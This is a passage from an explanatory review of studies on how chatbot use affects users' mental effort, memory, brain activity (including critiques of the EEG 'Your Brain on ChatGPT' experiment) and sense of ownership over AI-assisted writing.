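In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic version in which people could check the chatbot's answers online. Participants answered 12 short-answer questions on topics such as the environmental threats to sea turtles. One group used Google with its AI summaries switched off, and the other used a chatbot running the language model Phi-3. The researchers analysed results from 56 people. The chatbot users rated the mental demand of the task at 4.4 out of 10, against 5.7 for the Google users, and reported less effort after each question (2.2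 against 2.8 out of 5). The two groups' answers were about equally accurate.

About half an hour later, everyone took a surprise memory test. The chatbot users got 43 percent right and the Google users 51 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that the groups remembered equally well. Marois and colleagues used separate items from the NASA-TLX, so their results can't show which kind of load fell.

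How people used the tool seems to have mattered more than which tool they had. Even the Google users pasted in 49 percent of their answers unchanged, compared with 58 percent for the chatbot users. In both groups, the people who pasted more remembered less. Among the chatbot users, the 17 who checked at least one answer on the web scored 51 percent on the memory test, and the 10 who never checked scored 30 percent. But the participants chose whether to check, and the more curious or careful ones might have remembered more anyway.

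### Three levels of help with taking notes

A comparison between a chatbot and a search engine changes many things at once. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, kept the tool the same and varied how much of the work it did. They recruited 30 University of Michigan students who said they had trouble taking notes. Each student watched three lectures of about nine minutes on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and took notes with a different level of help each time:

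- With minimal help, the system displayed a live transcript of the lecture.
- With intermediate help, it displayed a short summary about every 15 seconds.
- With automated notes, it displayed a structured block of notes every minute or two.

In all three conditions, students could type their own notes, drag in the AI's text, or ignore it. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between students. After each lecture, the students took a short test without their notes and then revised their answers with the notes in front of them.

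| Measure | Transcript | Short summaries | Automated notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book test score | about 11.9 | 13.88 | 10.28 |
| Score after revising with notes | about 13.3 | 15.29 | 12.12 |
| Overall mental effort (1–9) | 5.17 | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| Extraneous: effort of writing notes oneself (1–7) | 3.77 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| Extraneous: effort of using the system (1–7) | 3.90 | 3.17 | 2.87 |
| Extraneous: effort of creating notes with the AI (1–7) | 3.93 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
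| Extraneous: effort of reading the AI's notes (1–7) | 4.57 | 3.07 | 2.93 |
| Germane: "fully engaged during the lecture" (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.77 | 4.33 |
| Germane: taking notes with the AI improved understanding (1–7) | 4.43 | 5.23 | 4.93 |
| Germane: reading the AI's notes improved understanding (1–7) | 4.23 | 4.83 | 5.23 |

Students did best with short summaries and worst with automated notes. The gap was nearly as large when students had their notes open, even though people often defend automated notes by saying that students can study them later. One student said they had expected the notes to help but then couldn't remember where anything was.

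The load ratings do little to explain the 3.6-point difference in test scores. Overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the conditions, although the paper's abstract mentions lower cognitive effort with automated notes. Intrinsic load did not differ significantly either, as the theory predicts when the lectures are similarly difficult. Ratings on several extraneous-load items were lowest with automated notes. But most of that drop came between the transcript and the short summaries, whereas the largest difference in test scores was between the summaries and the automated notes.

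One reason may be that Chen and colleagues counted the effort of writing one's own notes as extraneous load. Some of that effort is typing, but students who write their own notes also have to decide what matters and put it in their own words, which is the kind of work that builds schemas. A lower score on that item could therefore mean that students did less of this useful work.

The germane items were no better a guide to learning. Students in the automated condition gave the highest ratings for how much reading the AI's notes had helped them understand, but they scored lowest. Self-rated engagement did not differ significantly between conditions. A company could easily have chosen the version that taught users least if it had compared the three by asking users how well they had understood the lecture.

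The students' behavior gives better support for the claim in the paper's title. In the two conditions with more help, they dragged about eight units of AI text into their notes with short summaries and ten with automated notes. They later modified 40 percent of the units from the summaries but only 8 percent of those from the automated notes. This is still indirect evidence of engagement, because finished notes need less editing than fragments. The researchers also compared only the original AI text with the final version, so they couldn't see changes a student made and then undid. Ten of the 30 students ignored the automated notes and wrote their own.

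The experiment had no condition without AI. Chen and colleagues considered one unnecessary because students could ignore the AI's text or minimise the panel. But a scrolling transcript can distract students who are trying to ignore it, and some said it did. Students who know the system is recording everything may also listen differently. The results therefore favor short summaries over automated notes for these students, but do not show whether either is better than taking notes without AI.

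### Load that AI adds

AI can also make a task more demanding, since the user has to read its answers, judge them and fit them into the work. To look for this effect, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Precision Proactivity*) paid 34 finance professionals to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks. The participants had up to ten hours and could use GPT-4o as much as they liked. Their prompts averaged 34 words, and the answers averaged 404.

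The researchers estimated load from the chat transcripts because stopping people every few minutes to fill in a questionnaire would have disrupted the work. They divided a company valuation into subtasks, such as choosing a discount rate, and had 87 other finance professionals correct the list. Then they marked every passage in the transcripts that dealt with a subtask.

The researchers estimated a subtask's intrinsic load by adding up scores for seven characteristics, including how open-ended it was and how much its parts depended on one another. Experts scored some subtasks, and the researchers used AI to extend the scores to the rest. Extraneous load was the mismatch between the user's question and the model's answer. Suppose an analyst asks how to project a company's cash flows and the model explains how to choose similar companies for comparison. Both are part of a valuation, but at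 different stages, so the analyst has to decide whether to follow the answer, save it for later or ignore it. The researchers used a map of financial concepts to judge how far each answer was from the question.

These numbers describe text, and Lepine and colleagues present them as theory-based estimates, not measurements of anyone's mental state. The extraneous score was moderately correlated with standard readability formulas. The researchers did not compare it with effort ratings, secondary tasks or physiological signals, so the score may miss load that a person feels but that doesn't show in the chat.

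Experts then graded each subtask of the finished valuations from 0 to 5. The main analysis covers 1,178 observations, each one person's work on a subtask they had discussed with the model. Grades were on average 0.47 points lower per standard deviation of extraneous load and 0.15 points lower per standard deviation of intrinsic load. People who used more of the AI's text in their reports got better grades, by 0.35 points per standard deviation, and this relationship was about the same whether load was high or low.

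Less experienced participants seemed to suffer more from extraneous load. Their grades fell by 0.61 points for each standard deviation increase in extraneous load, compared with 0.22 points for more experienced participants, which was not statistically different from zero. Cognitive load theory predicts this pattern because experts' schemas leave them more capacity to deal with a confusing answer. However, the comparison is based on only 33 people, even though each completed multiple subtasks.

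The strongest predictor of lower grades in the conversations was task switching, when the model brought up subtasks that the user hadn't asked about. Answers that included distant concepts also predicted lower grades, but not once the researchers accounted for task switching. A long answer that sticks to the question may therefore do little harm. Lepine and colleagues suggest that a model should answer the question first, then list other topics the user can choose to open. They haven't tested this design.

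Users who combined closely related subtasks in a prompt tended to produce better work, though the added complexity gave them more to think about at once. Similar combinations in the model's answers had no clear relationship with quality. Perhaps the users who wrote such prompts already understood how the parts of a valuation fit together and would have done well anyway.

Users also contributed to the confusion. After a disorganised prompt, both the model's answer and the user's next prompt tended to be disorganised. The model's answers had no clear effect on the next prompt once the researchers controlled for how the user had been writing before. So neither the user nor the model reliably made a disorganised conversation clearer.

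All of these are correlations. A subtask that is hard in ways the intrinsic score misses could confuse the user, lead the model off topic and lower the grade, even if the model's answer had no effect on the grade. The grades also measure assisted performance, not whether the participants became better at valuing companies. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Pooled results and surveys

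Deng and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis, *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, found that students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who didn't. This result can't show which kind of load fell, because it covers overall effort and averages across very different uses of the tool. Lawson and colleagues point out that ChatGPT served as a grammar checker in some studies and as a personal tutor in others.

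Surveys can ask about each kind of load, but correlations between the answers don't show whether AI use changes it. *Generative AI in Academic Reading* surveyed 274 undergraduates to examine how reading with AI tools influences how much students read and which strategies they use. Its statistical model assumes that AI use affects intrinsic, extraneous and germane load, which in turn affect reading behavior. But students may turn to AI because they already find academic texts hard, and students who already read little may be the ones who ask for summaries. Each of these explanations could produce the same correlations, so a larger survey of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

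### When is a fall in load a gain?

A load score can't answer this question alone. Researchers also need to know what people can do without the tool.

The note-taking experiment gives a plausible example of a gain. Students found the AI's short summaries much easier to read than its transcript, and their closed-book scores were about two points higher with the summaries. The theory predicts this result if making sense of a raw transcript during a lecture is extraneous load. The students still had to choose what to keep and fit it into their own notes.

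Whether someone gains also depends on why they are doing the task. In the experiment by Marois and colleagues, the chatbot gave equally accurate answers for less effort, so a person who wants to know what threatens sea turtles, and will never need the answer again, is better off using it. A student preparing for a biology exam should be more cautious, because she needs to remember the answer and the experiment could not rule out a sizeable loss of memory. A test after half an hour is also a poor guide to what she will remember on exam day.

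Beginners are the hardest case because confusing answers seem to hurt them most, but they also have the most left to learn. Lepine and colleagues worry that muddled conversations could keep less experienced professionals from building the schemas that would eventually make them less dependent on AI. A tool that leaves them nothing to work out could have the same effect. A trainee analyst who asks about discount rates would probably benefit from a clear explanation that leaves her to choose the rate and defend it.

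## What did the EEG study of essay writing with ChatGPT show?

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known experiment on AI and mental effort, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and asked them about their essays afterward. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between signals from different parts of the scalp, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. The researchers saw this as a sign of "cognitive debt". The quoting result is solid but narrow. The brain recordings are much harder to interpret, and the evidence that a debt builds up over time is weak.

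### Four sessions over four months

Kosmyna and colleagues recruited participants from universities in the Boston area and randomly assigned 18 to each group. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions, using the same tool (or none) each time. They had 20 minutes per essay and answered prompts from the SAT, a US college admission test. They wore an EEG headset while writing, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Human teachers and an AI judge scored the essays.

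Only 18 people took part in the fourth session. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and nine who had written without tools now used ChatGPT. All of them wrote about a topic they had already covered in an earlier session.

### What the connectivity measure estimates

EEG electrodes pick up the weak electric fields that large groups of brain cells produce when they fire together. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) notes that EEG can follow changes from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where in the brain they come from.

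Kosmyna and colleagues measured links between electrodes with the dynamic directed transfer function, which is based on prediction. Suppose one electrode is on the forehead and another is at the back of the head. A statistical model predicts the signal at the back from the recent signals at all the electrodes. If the forehead signal contributes a lot to the prediction, the link from front to back gets a high value. The link from back to front has a separate value. Researchers repeat the calculation over time and for brain rhythms of different speeds. With 32 electrodes, there are 992 one-way links (32 × 31) for each rhythm.

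A high value means that activity at one electrode helps predict later activity at another. It doesn't prove that one brain area sent information to the other, because a third area could be driving both.

### How much did connectivity differ?

Kosmyna and colleagues report that brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. In the alpha band (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second), they counted 79 significant connections for the group without tools and 42 for the ChatGPT group. In the slower theta band, the counts were 65 and 29. They concluded that people's brains were less active when they had more help from tools.

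Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Commentary on Kosmyna*, argue that these counts are easy to misread. A connection counted as "significant" if it was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so the 42 alpha connections were those that were stronger in people using ChatGPT. A connection that was very strong in both groups would not have counted for either. A group with fewer significant connections therefore didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.

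The groups' ranking by connectivity also varied between frequency bands. In the faster beta band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools. In some bands, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group.

It's also unclear how many of the differences arose by chance. Stanković and colleagues infer that Kosmyna and colleagues ran a separate test for each pair of electrodes, up to a limit of 1,000, without explaining how they chose the pairs. If the groups didn't differ at all, 1,000 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce about 50 significant results on average. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they don't say how strict the correction was, and they compare the reported p-values only with 0.05. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 79 and 42 connections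 would survive a proper correction.

The sample of 54 was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80 percent chance, but even that would require about 100 participants. Under the same assumptions, a study with 54 has only about an even chance of detecting the effect. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only large differences reach statistical significance.

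Even so, the groups' brain activity probably differed, because composing an essay and prompting a chatbot are different tasks. The size of the difference and the neat ordering of the three groups are less certain.

### Why weaker connectivity need not mean less thinking

Even a perfectly measured drop in connectivity could have several explanations. Someone writing without tools spends most of the 20 minutes planning, composing and typing, while someone with ChatGPT may spend much of that time writing prompts, reading the answers and choosing what to keep. The researchers acknowledge on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that they didn't divide the task into stages such as generating ideas and writing. The ChatGPT users may have thought just as hard as the others while composing, but spent less time on it. This would still be a change in engagement, but a screen recording would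 show it more directly than EEG.

Stanković and colleagues suggest other explanations, including shifts in attention, a change of strategy and lower motivation. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's problems include its assumptions about knowledge as well as technical flaws.

EEG studies of mental workload usually measure power, the strength of a rhythm at a given electrode, whereas connectivity is how signals at different electrodes relate. According to *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026), higher workload typically goes with more theta power at the front of the head and less alpha power further back. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) therefore predicts that programmers working without AI will show more theta and less alpha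 power. Kosmyna and colleagues didn't analyse power, which they list as a limitation. They treat stronger alpha connectivity as a sign of engagement, although a drop in alpha power usually indicates harder mental work. Both can be true because power and connectivity are different properties of the signal, but less alpha connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking.

The experiment's results also show that connectivity is a poor guide to memory. The search group reportedly had weaker connectivity than the group without tools, but its members could quote from their essays just as well.

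### Who could quote their own essay?

After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written and to say whose essay it was. The first session is the best test of quoting, because participants could expect the question in later sessions.

| First session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not quote correctly | 15 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
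| Claimed full ownership | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claimed no ownership | 3 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The small sample does little to weaken the quoting result. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap as large as 15 versus 2 would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000.

Quoting an essay is a weak test of understanding it. Someone who pasted in a paragraph never had to find the words for it, so it's not surprising that she couldn't repeat them a few minutes later, but she might still be able to explain and defend the argument. Another writer might remember her opening sentence perfectly without knowing whether her argument works. Stanković and colleagues add that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to memorise, and that Kosmyna and colleagues don't explain well enough how they matched quotations to essays. The interviewers also asked participants about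 their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report the results.

The search group's score counts against the idea that relying on any tool harms memory, because its members used an outside source and still did as well as people with no tools (p = 1). Almost everyone in both groups passed, so the test was too easy to rule out a small harm. Still, the result suggests that memory depended on whether people put the sentences together themselves. This fits Marois and colleagues' finding that people who pasted more remembered less, whether they used a chatbot or Google.

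### Did ChatGPT users feel that the essays were theirs?

The clearest difference in ownership was between the group without tools, where nearly everyone claimed full ownership of their essays, and the groups using ChatGPT or a search engine. Kosmyna and colleagues report the lowest ownership in the ChatGPT group, the only one in which some people said the essay wasn't theirs at all. But in the first session, half of the ChatGPT users claimed full ownership, compared with a third of the search users.

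Some participants answered in shares, such as half and half, which is closer to saying who wrote the essay than to saying it feels like "mine". Stanković and colleagues point out that these answers may be accurate, because a person who had ChatGPT write half the essay is right to claim only half. They therefore reject the paper's further claim that ChatGPT users had a diminished sense of "cognitive agency", which the interview questions didn't measure. They also note that the paper reports some interview answers for only some of the participants and doesn't explain why.

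People could evidently feel that an essay was entirely theirs without being very satisfied with it. The group without tools was the least satisfied in the first session and never became as satisfied as the search group, although the paper's discussion says the group without tools reported higher satisfaction.

### Cognitive debt and the fourth session

Kosmyna and colleagues use "cognitive debt" to mean that repeatedly relying on AI saves mental effort now but causes harm later, such as weaker critical thinking or less creativity. The metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to taking on debt because it saves time at first but slows later work.

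Showing cognitive debt requires evidence that earlier use of a tool caused a harm that remains once the tool is gone. The first three sessions can't provide this because no one switched tools. The claim therefore depends on the fourth session, mainly on the nine people who had used ChatGPT and then wrote without it. They showed reduced alpha and beta connectivity, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement.

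But these nine were writing without tools for the first time in the experiment, while the original no-tools group had practised it three times. They were also returning to a familiar topic, which might demand less thought from anyone. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding groups that write about a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Without these groups, researchers can't separate the effect of past ChatGPT use from the effects of practice, familiarity and the switch itself.

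The nine people who moved in the other direction, from writing alone to using ChatGPT, seemed to do better. They showed activity over areas at the front and back of the head, similar to that of search users, and the paper's abstract reports higher memory recall. But they had already written about the topic in their own words, so they may have been drawing on that earlier work. The paper also contradicts itself on recall. According to Stanković and colleagues, one passage reports more accurate quoting among the people who gave up ChatGPT, while the discussion reports the opposite. Until the researchers resolve this, the fourth session can't support a claim that either group had better recall.

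The abstract nevertheless says that over four months ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". This wording treats weaker brain connectivity as poor performance, but an EEG recording has no correct score. The whole study lasted four months, and most participants wrote only three short essays for it. Those in the ChatGPT group used the tool for about an hour in the experiment, and their use of it elsewhere could easily have outweighed that.

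The researchers are more cautious on their website, where they call the study preliminary and warn that its results may not generalise to other tasks or AI models. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain rot" or "harm". They explain that they released the paper before peer review to get feedback quickly.

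The term "cognitive debt" has since spread, and its meaning has changed. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which students delegate work, become less able to do it themselves and so delegate more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) contrasts this with how the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term, to mean a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model that defines the debt as work produced with AI that a person could not independently reproduce, verify or correct. In the model, people can repay the debt by practising without help, and they add none if they use AI only as a tutor that makes them reason for themselves.

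Based on that last definition, a teacher could use a more direct test than EEG by taking the tool away and asking the student to rebuild the argument or find a mistake in it.

### Brain recordings from other kinds of AI use

Two later studies recorded brain activity during other kinds of AI-assisted learning, and neither found the pattern that Kosmyna and colleagues reported. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared high school students who used AI in different ways with students who worked without it. The EEG differences were not significant (p > .29). Activity in the faster beta and gamma rhythms was slightly lower without AI, but this could easily be chance. The study measured power at the front of the head instead of connectivity, and the researchers say they would need more electrodes and a larger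 sample to detect subtle effects. The results therefore don't confirm a large drop in brain activity with AI, but a smaller drop is still possible.

It also shows that conclusions about engagement depend on the measure used. The researchers calculated "engagement" by dividing beta and gamma activity by alpha and theta activity, so stronger alpha activity lowers a student's score. Kosmyna and colleagues instead took stronger alpha connectivity as a sign of more engagement.

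The other study, *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, points in the opposite direction to the essay experiment. This randomised trial with dental students used near-infrared light to track changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Students with AI support showed higher activation than the control group in all four regions examined, including the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. They were practising a skill, and the AI couldn't do that for them in the way ChatGPT can write an essay for a student. As with other bodily signals, though, the higher activation doesn't show whether they were thinking harder about the procedure or just had more to attend to while carrying it out.

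## What do ratings of ownership reveal about a user's involvement?

In the EEG study, half of the ChatGPT users claimed full ownership of their first essay, though most of the group couldn't quote a sentence from it. Those who claimed full ownership may have exaggerated their part, or they may have supplied the argument and left the wording to ChatGPT. We can't tell which from the rating alone, because people can feel that a text is theirs for several reasons.

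In the early 2000s, the management scholars Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks developed a theory of this feeling, psychological ownership, to explain why employees become possessive about jobs and ideas that legally belong to someone else. They proposed that people develop the feeling by controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing themselves in it. A gardener who rents a plot may come to feel it's hers because she decides what grows there, knows which corner floods and has spent her weekends digging it.

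Someone who writes an essay alone usually controls it, knows it well and has invested themselves in it, but AI can separate these three sources of ownership. A person who writes a detailed prompt controls the content without working on the sentences. Another may spend an hour checking an AI draft and know it thoroughly without having chosen its argument. Only investment of self is close to cognitive engagement, so ownership can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how hard someone thought.

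### Felt ownership, credit, responsibility and legal rights

*Who Shaped What?* (2026) treats psychological ownership as separate from authorship and attribution. Suppose an analyst has a chatbot write most of a report for her manager. She may feel that the report isn't really hers and still put only her own name on it. If a figure is wrong, she is responsible for it, and her employer probably holds any copyright.

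Ownership, authorship, credit and responsibility can diverge. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes responsibility without ownership in peer review, and ownership without credit in creative work. However, *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues in which people attributed both less authorship and less responsibility to creators who had received more outside help. This did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI.

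Legal ownership depends on statutes and contracts, not on whether the writer feels the work is theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues noted in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) that countries' laws on AI-generated work differed greatly at the time.

### Wording the question

In the Psychological Ownership Scale, which Linn Van Dyne and Jon Pierce published in 2004 for use in workplaces, employees rate statements such as "This is MY organization." Researchers who study AI usually write their own short versions about a text, and these often combine several ideas. For example, one four-question version averages ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. A writer who accepts responsibility for a text she feels no connection to would get a middling score.

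Other researchers ask about contributions instead of feelings. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) uses seven-point agreement scales with items such as "I feel I contributed to the core ideas in the writing" and "Overall, I feel AI contributed to the writing." People rate themselves and the AI separately, so both can score highly. A slider that divides the work between "me" and "AI" lowers the user's share whenever the AI's share rises, so it can't distinguish a user who did less from one who did just as much while the AI did more.

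*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), a small study, asked students whether they would submit their essay as their own work. Of those with limited access to AI, 62.5 percent said yes. But a student's answer may depend as much on the rules of her course as on how she feels about the essay.

People mean different things by ownership, even when they answer the same question. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) defined it as having their own ideas in the text, or as doing the writing themselves. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) found that academic and non-fiction writers cared most about owning the content, while fiction writers cared most about style and voice. An academic and a novelist who both let AI polish their sentences could therefore give very different ownership ratings.

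The format of the question matters too. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with several interfaces that made users do more before or after getting an answer. Participants rated their ownership lowest with ordinary ChatGPT and only a little higher with one of the other interfaces, User Echo. But when they later named the interface that had given them the greatest sense of ownership, they chose User Echo second most often among the alternatives to ordinary ChatGPT.

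### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on the gap between how much people feel they own a text and whom they credit as its author. They ran them in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. In July, 30 people each made four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI drafts, and were given a fourth written by the AI. The AI was GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Participants then posted the cards on a website, typed in an author, and used a slider from "me" to "AI" to answer "To whom should this text belong?"

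Participants rated all three kinds of AI postcard as belonging more to the AI than the postcard they had written themselves. But for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, and most of the others entered only their own name. Draxler and colleagues called this the AI ghostwriter effect. Some participants defended leaving the AI out by describing it as a tool for saying what the writer wants to say, while others said the omission felt like cheating.

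In December 2022, the researchers showed 96 people two postcards written by AI, but said that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written one of them and AI the other. This time participants picked the authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. The researchers concluded that people credit AI less readily than humans, but the test statistic they report (31.92) is too large to come from the difference between those two counts.

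The rise in people crediting the AI, from less than a quarter to about three quarters, is more informative. The second experiment differed in other ways, but offering "AI" as an option probably made people more likely to choose it, so a byline partly depends on the form used to collect it. Crediting the AI was also only weakly correlated with the slider ratings of ownership (0.24), so it revealed little about felt ownership. Even the slider is an imperfect measure of feeling, because participants used it to rate who the text *should* belong to. Both experiments took place before journals such as *Nature* issued rules on crediting AI, so people might answer differently now.

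### Do longer prompts restore ownership?

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) varied how much of a story came from the user. Each of 31 people produced four stories of 150 to 200 words, one written alone and three generated by GPT-3.5 from prompts of different lengths. The researchers measured ownership with the four-question average described above and used software to estimate how close each prompt was in meaning to the finished story.

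| Average | 3-word prompt | 50–100 words | 150–200 words | Wrote alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 1.80 | 3.90 | 4.57 | 6.29 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.61 | 2.68 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| Effort (1–7) | 1.39 | 3.39 | 3.94 | 4.35 |
| Similarity of user's text to story (0–1) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1 |

The low ownership ratings for three-word prompts seem accurate, because these users had typed little more than the three nouns that the story had to include. With longer prompts, people added plot details and saw them appear in the story.

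The last two columns give a reason not to treat ownership as a measure of mental work. People rated writing a long prompt about as demanding as writing the whole story, with no significant difference in mental demand or effort, but they felt much less ownership of the prompted story, in which the AI had replaced their sentences with its own.

In a second experiment with 34 people, even longer prompts didn't increase ownership. It averaged 4.69 with prompts of at least 150 words and 4.54 with prompts of at least 200, compared with 6.19 for writing alone. In the first experiment, ownership correlated strongly with similarity (0.75), effort (0.66) and mental demand (0.65). In the second, where every prompt was long, none of these correlations exceeded 0.48. Ownership ratings can apparently distinguish someone who typed three words from someone who wrote a story, but they are less precise about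 differences between people who all contributed a lot.

In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), Joshi and Vogel then tried to encourage long prompts without requiring them, by making short ones tiresome to submit. Unless users wrote 150 words, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down up to 225 times. Among 29 people, the median ownership rating on a 100-point scale was 28 with an ordinary button, 41 when they had to hold the button down and 47.5 with the slider.

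One participant who pumped a slider felt "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it", although the pumping added nothing to the story. The ownership ratings fit this remark, as they were only weakly related to prompt length (0.28) and more strongly related to mental demand (0.50) and effort (0.42). If irrelevant work can make a story feel more like the user's own, a high ownership rating is doubtful evidence that the user thought about the story.

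But the experiment can't establish that, because the median prompt also grew from 15 words to 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Some of the added ownership may have come from writing more. Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so they may have become more interested in the task by the time they tried the others. When 30 new participants received AI suggestions for expanding their prompts, the median length with the delay or slider rose to about 150 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than without the suggestions.

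### Can a small contribution produce a high rating?

The evidence on minor edits is mixed. In the postcard experiment, people felt more in control when they could change up to 30 words than when they just received a card, but the increase in ownership was not significant. With 30 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest increase. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study by Wasi and colleagues in which people felt more control and accountability when they edited AI suggestions or used only some of them. Some high ratings are accurate. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), people who reported very high ownership explained that they had ignored or modified the AI's suggestions.

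In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), 30 people read short factual texts with AI summaries in the margin. For one text, readers pressed a button and the AI chose three passages to summarise. For another, they selected the passages themselves. The AI wrote every word in both cases, but the median ownership rating was 7 out of 100 when the AI chose the passages and 50 when the reader did.

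To choose a passage, a reader has to decide what matters, and some participants said this made them read the text properly. Participants who chose a passage also spent about 39 seconds longer on the task, but there was no significant difference in reading comprehension two hours later. A brief decision can evidently increase ownership a lot without a detectable gain in comprehension.

### Remembering whose idea it was

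All of these ratings assume that people know what they contributed. That may be reasonable a minute after they finish, but Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, found that people often get this wrong a week later. They asked 184 people for ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants did each step either alone or by copying from a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

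| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row matters most for ownership. Guessing between two possible answers would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 37.7 percent suggests a systematic error. When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. For these items, they were also slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

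The study's design probably contributed to the error. Participants saw the sentence again but not the few keywords that had stated the idea, and many said they judged by writing style. Using the style of a sentence to decide whose idea it was would work only when the idea and the wording came from the same source. The same error could easily happen outside the laboratory, when people reread a finished report without the chat that produced it. Psychologists had already found that people unknowingly claim others' ideas after brainstorming with them.

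A student who says a week later that the argument in her essay was her own may therefore be sincere but mistaken. People can also misjudge how much they set the direction of the work. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, cite an analysis of real conversation logs that credited the AI with 11 to 26 percent of the contributions that shaped users' goals. They take this to mean that users overestimate their own contribution.

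### Checking ratings against the text

Researchers can try to avoid these errors by comparing the finished text with what the AI suggested. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people read a short story, then completed an analytical and a creative writing task, one of them with an AI suggestion. The researchers calculated how closely each answer matched the suggestion in vocabulary, structure, meaning and sentiment.

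The vocabulary measure, Jaccard similarity, is the simplest:

similarity = different words found in both texts / different words found in either text

If the AI suggests "duty defeats friendship", a student who writes "friendship defeats duty" scores 1 for using the same three words, even though she has reversed the claim. Another student who keeps the idea but writes "the policeman puts his job before an old friend" scores 0.

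Similarity scores also need a baseline, since people who write about the same story will use some of the same words. Welzel and Vincent therefore compared answers written without AI to the suggestion that other participants had seen. The average Jaccard score was 0.093 for those answers and 0.108 for answers written with the suggestion (p = .050). Matching sentiment rose from 0.040 to 0.092 (p = .004). Similarity of meaning rose from 0.642 to 0.676, which was not significant. The researchers ran several such tests and describe them as exploratory. Differences this small can suggest that AI influenced a group but can't show how much of one person's answer came from the AI.

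Participants' own accounts didn't match the scores well. Thirty-seven of the 47 said they had used the suggestion, 22 in the creative task and 15 in the analytical one. But vocabulary and structure became significantly more similar only in the analytical task, where the AI gave a complete answer. In the creative task, it offered bullet points, which people could follow without repeating the wording. Of those who used a suggestion, 22 said it had given them direction and 10 mentioned its wording. Their accounts may still have been accurate, because taking direction from a suggestion may leave little trace in the vocabulary.

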